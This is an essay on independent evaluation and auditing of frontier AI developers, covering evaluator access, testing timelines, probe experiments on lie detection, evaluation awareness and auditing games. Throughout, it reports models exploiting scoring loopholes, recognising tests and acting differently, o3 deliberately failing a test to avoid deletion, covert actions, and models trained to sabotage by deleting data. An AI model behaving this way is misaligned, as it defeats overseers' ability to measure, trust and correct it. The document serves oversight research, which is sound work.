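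METR spent part of 2026 on an investigation of this kind at Anthropic, and Zvi summarises its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from about 1.3 to 3, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The data on internal models made it hard to argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. Zvi adds that someone who looked only at released models could still have argued this. Readers outside the company cannot follow the whole argument, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

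In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from its models automating research was very low, and judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. A reviewer can find an argument weak without learning whether its conclusion is false. By the autumn, METR was trying to measure the acceleration itself.

### After an incident

In late July 2026 METR published a separate list of questions for outside investigators of AI incidents. The list is about propensities, meaning what a model tends to do when it has the opportunity. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, part of the list concerns root causes: whether investigators can trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs that rewarded it, whether it appeared suddenly or unexpectedly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably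 deal with the causes.

A company in a hurry is most likely to skip the question about remedies. In Anthropic's three cases, a miscommunication had left test environments connected to the open internet. Cutting the connection is sensible and would prevent the same accident. But according to Zvi, in two of the cases the model kept attacking when it should have realised that the target was real. Cutting the connection doesn't address that tendency, which could recur wherever the model has internet access for a legitimate purpose.

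To answer such questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. Investigators may have to revise their questions as they go. MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that in the Hugging Face case, major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

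### What OpenAI's playbook leaves out

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that evaluators state in every report what claim the test was meant to support. OpenAI recognises three main kinds of claim: that a model can do something when the test draws out its best performance, that safeguards hold up against a given behaviour or attack, and that one model does better than another under equal conditions.

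Much of the document concerns the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry. A poor harness can make a capable model look weak. The playbook also lists ways a result can go wrong. The model may exploit a loophole in the scoring, refuse the task, have seen the answers in training or underperform deliberately, or the task may be impossible to complete as written. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the first results suggested that the model could do tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from loopholes, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

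| Question | METR's 2026 proposals | OpenAI's playbook |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most this model can do? | Outside the three areas, though METR tests it elsewhere | Yes |
| How do two models compare under equal conditions? | Outside the three areas | Yes |
| Do the safeguards withstand a determined attacker? | Outside the three areas | Yes |
| Could the company's own agents do serious harm unnoticed? | Yes | No |
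| Has a model misbehaved in internal use, and could training hide worse? | Yes | Set aside |
| How much is AI speeding up AI research? | Yes | No |
| What caused an incident, and will the remedy work? | Yes | No |

A footnote in the playbook sets aside questions about misalignment and propensity, on the ground that researchers need to better understand how the harness affects such tests. That is a fair technical reason, because a harness that lets a model work longer also gives it more chances to misbehave, so the choice of harness could change the result a good deal. The playbook's emphasis on stating the claim and looking for errors would also improve any answer to METR's questions.

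Still, the division is convenient for a developer. An evaluator can test most of the playbook's claims with a model, a set of tasks and some computing time, but answering METR's questions requires access to the company's incident records, training details and staff. Someone who followed the playbook perfectly could measure very well what a model can do without learning that the same model had recently misbehaved inside the company.

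### How contracts set the scope

The agreement between an evaluator and a developer usually settles which of these questions the evaluator may pursue. Brundage and colleagues describe most such agreements as individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and say that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of the work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic had sorted its outside evaluators into three tiers by October 2026. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and may publish without permission. The top tier, which only METR had reached, adds access similar to an employee's, but Anthropic's staff still may not share customer data, legally privileged material or details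 of model architecture with evaluators in that tier.

The same evaluator can work under very different terms within a few weeks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined another part of the August report for METR. They agreed to the review before the new arrangements, used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had a right to veto publication but did not use it. All of this rightly appears at the top of the review, because a reader who learned only that METR had reviewed the section would probably imagine a much deeper examination.

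An evaluation with a narrow scope can produce a true but misleading finding. The playbook cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested how far models could get through simulated cyberattacks. When the institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. If a contract had covered only 10 million tokens, the evaluator could have accurately reported the lower score, and many readers would have mistaken it for the limit of what the model could do. OpenAI itself recommends that reports describe such a score as performance at a given budget.

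An evaluation's scope can also exclude the source of the danger. An evaluator might be hired to test the version of a model that customers will use, with its filters on, and correctly find that it refuses dangerous requests. Meanwhile, the company's researchers may be using a version without filters that can change the company's code. The evaluator's report would be accurate, but a headline such as "independent testers find model safe" would be wrong.

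### The whole company or one narrow question

Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, which means reaching a wrong conclusion about a whole system from one part of it. Such errors are their main reason for wanting auditors to examine organisations, and the incidents at Anthropic support their case. The test environment there was not sealed, because people had misunderstood each other. Testing how often the model could escape from a sealed environment would not have revealed this. An evaluator would have found it by asking who checked the environment before the test and who was watching while it ran.

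Auditors who examine the whole organisation can also follow a problem across departments. For example, the training team may know that it penalised some behaviour, and the monitoring team may know that reports of that behaviour have fallen, but these facts are worrying only when someone considers them together.

The main argument for narrow questions is that evaluators can answer them. There is no agreed method for answering "Is this company handling its risks well?", and two careful teams could spend months on it and disagree without being able to say why. If the question is how many of 200 tasks the model completed, others can check the answer and compare it with next year's. A small team with six weeks will learn more from five narrow questions than from one broad one. Broad questions also make it easier to reach a soft conclusion, since almost any company can find some evidence that its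 practices are "generally sound".

Each case has merit, and they conflict less than they seem to. Brundage and colleagues allow individual audits to focus on particular areas, provided that auditors together cover all of them. They also want auditors to be able to adjust the scope as issues emerge. I'd have auditors ask narrow questions within a wide scope. If a team testing a model discovers that the test environment is connected to the internet, it should be able to ask why, even if the contract mentions only the model.

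### One question turned into five

Suppose that a developer has an unreleased model that writes code for its researchers, and an evaluator wants to know whether it is safe to use internally. As it stands, nobody can answer that question. She could replace it with these:

| Answerable question | Where the answer would come from | Could an outsider have framed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In the past month, how often did the model act against its instructions, and what were the ten worst cases? | Logs and incident reports | Yes |
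| 2. Did the detector that counts those cases also affect the model's score in training? | Training records and the engineers who set up the runs | No. She would have to know which detector the company uses, and for what |
| 3. Can separate copies of the model leave each other messages in the company's software store? | System permissions and a search of the store | No. She would have to know that the copies share one |
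| 4. In a staged exercise, what share of harmful actions did staff notice in time to stop them? | A test that the evaluator runs with the company's consent | Yes |
| 5. How much faster does research go with the model than without it, and has it reached the level named in the company's policy? | Project records, experiments and data on internal models | Yes, if the policy is public |

The answers depend on one another. A low count in answer to question 1 is reassuring only if the detector played no part in training and staff did well in the staged exercise. If copies of the model can exchange messages, the evaluator may also have to repeat tests that treated the copies as independent.

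If an outsider had asked a general version of question 2, such as whether training might be hiding bad behaviour, the developer could have sincerely replied that it had no reason to think so. That reply is much harder to give to someone who names the detector and asks to see the training settings.

Almost nobody outside OpenAI would have thought to ask Question 3 before September 2026. Now that the company has disclosed what its models did, any evaluator can ask Google or Anthropic the same question.

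## Getting the evidence: access, time and computing power

Evaluators need enough access to answer the questions they ask. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in could study records of what the main model involved had done but could not query it. They therefore could not test whether it would do the same again in a similar situation. METR had asked for exactly this test in its list of questions for such investigations, from the month before.

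*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what an evaluator needs into access to the model, information about it and time. Running the tests also takes computing power.

### What each kind of access lets an evaluator check

The right-hand column gives examples of claims a developer might make. An evaluator without the access listed in the same row would have to take each claim on trust.

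| Kind of access | What an evaluator can do with it | A claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries before release | Set the model tasks and read its answers | The model we launch next week is no better at hacking than the last one |
| Versions without safeguards | Separate what the model cannot do from what it refuses to do | The model doesn't know how to make a biological weapon |
| Raw chain of thought | Read the model's full written reasoning, where customers may see only a summary | The model never wrote that it was being tested |
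| Fine-tuning | Train the model further and see which abilities come out | A thief who retrained the model could not make it dangerous |
| White-box access | Read and alter activations, the numbers a model computes as it works | The model does not silently recognise tests |
| Training data | Search the material the model learned from | We removed papers on dangerous viruses before training |
| Internal documents and staff | Compare public claims with the company's records | We published our bad test results along with the good ones |

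Once a model is on sale, any customer has black-box access. Access is most useful to evaluators before then, while the developer can still change its plans. Charnock and colleagues add that the public version is poorly suited to testing, because its filters can hide the model's capabilities and usage limits can stop an evaluator from running enough tests.

If a model with its safeguards on refuses to explain how to grow a virus, the evaluator learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not whether the model knew the answer. That matters because filters sometimes fail, and someone who steals the weights can run the model without them. Safety training may also suppress an ability without removing it. If the model still fails after the evaluator fine-tunes it on similar tasks, she has better reason to think it lacks the ability.

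Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning as grey-box access, a middle category that gives evaluators a limited view of the model's inner workings. Grey-box access also includes the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model answers a question with a single word and picks a dangerous one once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only the answers needs thousands of attempts to measure that rate, while one who sees the probabilities can read the rate from a single attempt.

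Auditors check claims about the company itself mostly through documents and interviews. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. If METR had been given the internal reports, it could have made the comparison itself. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see records of how a developer uses its computing hardware, because a gap in those records could mean that the company is training a model it hasn't mentioned.

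### What has changed since 2024

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024), set out the early case against black-box audits. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, summarises some of its objections: evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, their own assumptions influence which ones they try, and without knowing the model's design they may misjudge what caused an answer. Charnock and colleagues also draw on the Casper paper when they call black-box methods unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden faults that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Even a very large number of ordinary tests may never include that trigger.

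These objections are about faults that an evaluator misses because she didn't try the right input. Since then, models have begun to notice that they are being tested, so even the right input may not give a representative answer. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, reports an experiment in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's model o3, something ordinary black-box access does not allow. When they removed passages in which the model suspected a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Neither rate measured after editing is the rate in ordinary use, since the editing may itself affect behaviour, but a test of the unedited model could have understated the rate by nearly half.

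Reading the chain of thought isn't enough either. Anthropic looked inside its model Claude Mythos Preview for signs that it recognised a test and found them at a rate of 6.5 per cent, while the model mentioned the possibility at a rate of only 0.8 per cent. With a newer tool that turns activations into readable text, the company found such signs 16 per cent of the time in cases where the model had said nothing. The rates evidently depend on the tool and the setting, and nobody has a true count to compare them with. Still, someone with only the written reasoning would have missed most of what Anthropic found.

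Apollo Research's main proposal is that if a company's own testers relied on some form of access, outside evaluators should get the equivalent unless the company can show that they don't need it. This is reasonable, though Apollo would itself use the access it is arguing for. It would have been a large change in January 2026, when Charnock and colleagues wrote that white-box methods had proved useful on openly available models but that no outside evaluator had yet tried them on a closed one. Evaluators had made progress in other ways. Some had received chains of thought, and the UK and US government institutes had tested several versions of the filters around OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

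### Levels of access and levels of assurance

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to define the term more precisely.

Access Level 1 provides black-box access, including versions without safeguards, the chain of thought and the ability to switch filters on and off. The evaluator also gets basic information such as the model's standing instructions and a list of its safeguards. This level might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk. Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and a description of how the company ran its own tests, and might suit a model with much greater abilities than its predecessor. Access Level 3 adds activations, full internal reports and details of the training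 data, and is meant for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. The first two levels allow at least 20 business days of testing, and the third allows more. Charnock and colleagues think developers could clearly provide Level 2 access today.

The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues describe something else, namely how far a reader can rely on an auditor's conclusion:

- **Level 1** takes a few weeks to a few months and uses mainly black-box access. The auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. She could easily miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, or anything that the company chose to hide.
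- **Level 2** takes months. Auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff in several departments and check that the model they are examining is the one customers use. They can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.
- **Level 3** lasts for years and gives auditors white-box access and the authority to examine any system or decision. They should catch most concealment, including large training runs that the company has not disclosed.
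- **Level 4** adds inspection of the computing hardware, unannounced visits and several separate audit teams. Its findings would be strong enough for rival countries to use in verifying a treaty.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a Level 2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

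Deep access to a single model doesn't by itself give a high level of assurance about the company, which may be using others.

### How long evaluators get

The EU code considers at least 20 business days (four weeks) appropriate for most risks and testing methods. In practice, evaluators have usually had less. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators have made public. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The figures below come from that list, which quotes system cards (the safety documents that accompany a release) and METR's reports.

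| Model and release date | Evaluator | Testing period |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 7 days for most of the work |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 21 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Up to 7 days |
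| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 14 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI was counting working days. Charnock and colleagues also report that the UK institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best case is GPT-5, which METR received 28 days before release, though it spent only three weeks on the evaluation. The list may not be typical of the industry, because many developers have never said how long their outside testers had.

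A week is long enough to run existing tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat the ones that went wrong. If a set of tests takes two days to run, an evaluator with three working days has no time to fix a mistake in her software and run the tests again. An eight-day test also cannot show how a model behaves over a month of continuous work.

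Apollo Research faced this limit with Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first version on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and the model went on sale on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Declining was more useful to the public than issuing a reassuring report on whatever it could have finished in time.

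Longer tests require the developer to assign more staff time to helping the evaluators, and it may have to delay the release. The model can also change during testing, so that the evaluators describe a version nobody will use. Repeating the most important tests on the final version would reduce that problem but take more time.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Charnock and colleagues doubt that an evaluator who lacks one kind of access can make up for it with another. They argue that even someone with the complete training data would find it very hard to detect a backdoor by black-box testing. Goyal and colleagues studied the same question experimentally, measuring how much worse an audit becomes when the auditor has less access and whether more data or computing power can compensate.

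They had small neural networks, called probes, do the auditing. A probe takes in whatever the auditor can see of the model under audit and estimates the property that she wants to know. The researchers varied three quantities:

- access, *ℓ*, which ran from the model's final output alone to all of its hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output
- data, *n*, the number of queries or transcripts available to the auditor
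- compute, *p*, the number of adjustable parameters in the probe

For each combination, they took the best score that any of their probe designs achieved, *P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*). They then joined combinations with equal scores into level curves, like contours on a map. If an auditor can give up some access, gain some data and stay on the same curve, she can trade one for the other at that rate. If more data doesn't change the score, no amount of it will make up for lost access. A better method might score higher with the same resources, so *P* is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

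**Measuring unfairness.** The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. The fairness gap is the difference between its average predictions for each group:

Δ = | E[*f*(*x*) | *a* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *a* = 0] |

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction for a person with characteristics *x*, and *a* marks the group. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of many sizes on artificial data, and gave the probes between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was fairly large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which any auditor with black-box access can see.

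The second task was to catch a dishonest developer that sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5 however much data or compute the researchers used. On average, including the model's numerical score added 0.08, the last hidden layer added another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

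The result probably overstates the value of access somewhat. The simulated developer chose a substitute input with a similar numerical score but did not try to match the activations in the hidden layers, as a more careful cheat might have. Goyal and colleagues reply, in effect, that many layers of activations are much harder to fake than a single answer.

The third task, detecting lies, used real language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Users asked the models whether certain statements were true. The models had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

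The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. More data therefore made up for most, but not all, of the missing access. How much it made up for differed between models, and only on Mistral's could extra data fully replace the hidden layers.

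The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model lied by changing its normal answer under pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More data often lowered scores slightly on these unfamiliar lies, and more access also lowered them for some, perhaps because the probes had learned features specific to one kind of lie. Access to a model's activations is therefore not enough to give an evaluator a working lie detector.

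Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and compute together for each purpose. Their results support this for fairness audits, where a company unwilling to reveal its model's internals could offer more queries instead. The results also suggest that a lie detector might need activations from only one layer, which is far less to ask for than the complete weights.

The results are harder to apply to a frontier developer. The researchers trained the probes on answers they knew to be right, but an evaluator in the field has no list of which replies were lies. Their contour plots show the best of 64 runs on the test data, and an evaluator couldn't pick that run without already knowing the answers. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs. Above all, "compute" in these experiments means the size of the probe, not the computing power needed to let a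 frontier model work on a long task. If such runs get too little computing power, as in the UK AI Security Institute's cyberattack tests, even an evaluator with excellent access will underestimate what the model can do.

### What developers stand to lose

Developers have serious reasons to be careful about access. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network, after which nobody could recall them. Charnock and colleagues point out that even token probabilities can reveal something about a model's size and design. They also worry that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and that a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues write that privacy law may restrict who can see certain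 data, and that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some technical information.

Hurel and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of access carry which dangers. They held three workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies, and Google supported the project. The result is a matrix with eight kinds of access down the side and eight kinds of danger across the top. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access, a medium rating that the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and a low rating that it contributes only indirectly. Part of the matrix looks like this, with a dash where Hurel and colleagues give no rating:

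| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |

The ability to change a model's internals ranks as the most dangerous kind of access overall. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after the work ends make the other dangers worse, so a developer should guard against both even when the evaluator can only send queries.

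Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "merely indicative". Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the examples don't involve evaluators. The matrix also leaves out what the public gains from each kind of access, so a high rating isn't enough to justify a refusal. Queries, for instance, get a high rating for bypassing safeguards, but millions of customers can also send them once the model is on sale. The row for reading internals groups activations with weights, although an evaluator who views some activations on the company's own computers doesn't get a copy of the model, as a thief who copied the weights would.

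### Testing without handing over the model

Developers can often let evaluators use a model without giving them a copy of it. The simplest way is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and let evaluators work through an interface, which can provide token probabilities, fine-tuning and some activations as well as answers. For more sensitive material, evaluators can work at the company's offices on its machines. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically and logs of which files each person opened. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where using that knowledge would be improper.

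Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that can see them can train its next model to pass them. A secure enclave, a sealed-off area of a computer chip, can protect both sides. The chip first provides a signed record of the program it will run, which both sides can check. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the test questions. The model answers them inside the enclave, and only the results that both sides agreed to release come out. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, built by the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

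Another technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a company prove mathematically that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data or the model. The company could use this to show that a published score came from the model it sells. Charnock and colleagues think such tools still need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large computations.

Both techniques work best when the evaluator knows in advance what she wants to compute. They are less suited to an investigation in which one strange transcript leads her to request another log, and then to ask to speak with the engineer who wrote the training code. That kind of work still depends on people the company trusts to examine its records and talk to its staff.

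Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. Under a related rule, financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and investors know to treat that as a warning.

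## Judging the answers: can evaluators find hidden faults?

Once an evaluator has her evidence, she has to decide what it proves. Often the model did nothing wrong in any of the tests, and that result is hard to interpret.

### What a clean result proves

The rule of thumb for clean tests, that the failure rate could still be about three divided by their number, follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its uses and that an evaluator runs *n* independent tests. The chance that the model passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a given failure rate would make a clean run less than 5 per cent likely, she can rule that rate out with 95 per cent confidence. The highest rate she can't rule out satisfies

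(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but an evaluator would need three million tests without a failure to lower that upper limit to one in a million. If a fault appears once in 10,000 uses, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 tests will miss it, and it will then appear about 100 times in a million uses.

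The tests also have to be independent. An evaluator who runs 50 scenarios 20 times each has run 1,000 tests. But if the model reacts to a scenario the same way every time, she has learned little more than she would from 50 tests, and the limit is nearer 6 per cent.

Even with independent tests, the bound holds only if the model behaves under test as it does in use and the evaluator notices every failure. Suppose that the model recognises most tests and behaves perfectly in those, so that only a fraction *u* of them show its usual behaviour. Suppose also that she notices only a fraction *d* of the failures that occur. Each test then reveals a failure with probability *p* × *u* × *d*, and the limit becomes

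*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *u* × *d*)

If *u* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.5, the 1,000 clean tests are consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 per cent, or 30,000 failures in a million uses. If the model recognises every test, *u* is zero and the tests put no upper limit on the failure rate.

Evaluators rarely know either number, and even deciding what counts as a failure takes judgement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks in June, the measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

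### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, is the main reason to doubt that *u* is close to one. Carmakers have exploited the same weakness in testing. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software detected an official emissions test, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More of the same laboratory tests would not have revealed the discrepancy, which researchers at West Virginia University had found by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

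Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, so investigators could look for the code and question the people responsible. But a model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, and there may be no line of code to find.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. It showed 12 models the records of 746 conversations and work sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which was which. Because the wording of the question affected the results, it used up to five questions chosen for each model from a list of 20. AUROC scores, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest, and OpenAI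 and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on a model's ability to detect tests unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. That assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. The choice of records also affects the scores. All the models judged conversations written by Claude to be more lifelike, and which model wrote a record explained about 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like it seemed. The real-use records came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic.

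According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. The model disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. If it behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, *u* would be 0.2, as in the example above. But these figures don't show whether the model changed its behaviour when it recognised a test.

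There is some evidence that models do act on it. In an Apollo Research experiment, o3 took covert actions more often once researchers removed its suspicions from its reasoning. O'Brien describes another case, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 a chemistry test along with a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then failed the test on purpose, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Deliberate underperformance of this kind is called sandbagging.

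Noticing a test need not make a model look safer. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse in a test because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. A model can also misjudge what the evaluator wants. The trade publication Forkast reported that in one of Apollo Research's sandbagging tests, a model tried to game the test but was entirely wrong about its purpose in about 70 per cent of samples. So an evaluator who knows that a model noticed the test still doesn't know in which direction to correct the result.

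Models often notice a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic found when it examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview. How often they do mention it can also change a lot. Li and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test 20 per cent of the time early in training and 80 per cent later. According to Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Opus 4.8 voiced such awareness more often than other recent models, but data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

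The most realistic test would be to watch the model in real use, but the records are private and by then people are already using the model. OpenAI researchers have suggested taking real conversations, deleting the last reply and having the new model write it instead. Li and colleagues found that such conversations still contained traces of the model that wrote the original, even when the new model rewrote the last nine messages. They recommend that evaluators publish a measure of evaluation awareness alongside each safety result. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company and tested both whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could distinguish tests from real use.

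### A game about sandbagging

It is hard to know how many faults evaluators miss, because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real model. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden fault in a model and another team tries to find it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such a game, run by the UK AI Security Institute. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, named Baobab, Cedar, Maple, Oak and Yew. Cedar did worse than it could on a wide range of tests, and Oak did so only on hacking tasks. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave Baobab and Maple strange habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to see whether the searchers would mistake these for signs of sandbagging.

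A blue team of about the same size had to identify the sandbaggers. It had the models' weights, so it could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but at first it could not train the models. After 160 person-hours, it had judged one of the five models correctly. It rightly suspected Oak, but it also suspected all three innocent models and concluded that only Cedar, the other sandbagger, should be deployed.

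The blue team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. For each test, it trained the model on a single correct solution and checked how far the score rose. Cedar's scores rose so sharply that the team caught it. The team also correctly cleared Maple, but it missed Oak, as its suspicion fell to 49 per cent, and it still wrongly suspected Baobab and Yew. It judged two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than chance.

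The blue team failed partly because it ran out of time for a test that would probably have exposed Oak. When the researchers later fine-tuned Oak on one correct solution to a hacking task, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. Probes for deception had pointed to Cedar in the first phase, but the team did not trust them because they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives. Yew was a small, ordinary model that the red team had padded with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected a model of that apparent size to do better and found its mistakes suspicious.

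With one blue team and so few models, the game can't give a reliable estimate of how often evaluators would succeed. In an easier trial game, a blue team with 40 person-hours caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. The rules of the final game may also have encouraged overconfidence, because the team could win only by assigning each sandbagger at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging.

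False alarms matter more in practice than in a game where two of the five models sandbag. Suppose that 5 in every 100 models sandbag, and that a method catches 80 per cent of them but also flags 20 per cent of the others. Out of 100 models, it would flag 4 that sandbag and 19 that don't, so only about one flag in six would be right. A developer could reasonably doubt such a flag, and one that wanted to ignore a true flag would have an excuse.

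An evaluator measuring only what a model can do may not need to decide whether it was sandbagging. Training on one correct solution brought out the full abilities of both Cedar and Oak, and Taylor and colleagues recommend it as a short-term precaution, even though it is less reliable for detecting sandbagging. If the score rises, the evaluator can report the higher figure without accusing anyone of sandbagging. This training requires permission to fine-tune, and it might not work as well on a model that had developed its own reasons to hide its abilities. It also doesn't help evaluators learn how a model tends to behave, because training a model to behave well doesn't reveal how it would have behaved without that training.

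### Finding sabotage and secret habits

Anthropic's researchers tried an easier search, for saboteurs that hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and added two innocent versions. Petri, which expands short instructions into long test conversations, produced about 2,100 transcripts. One of the researchers, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to examine the results.

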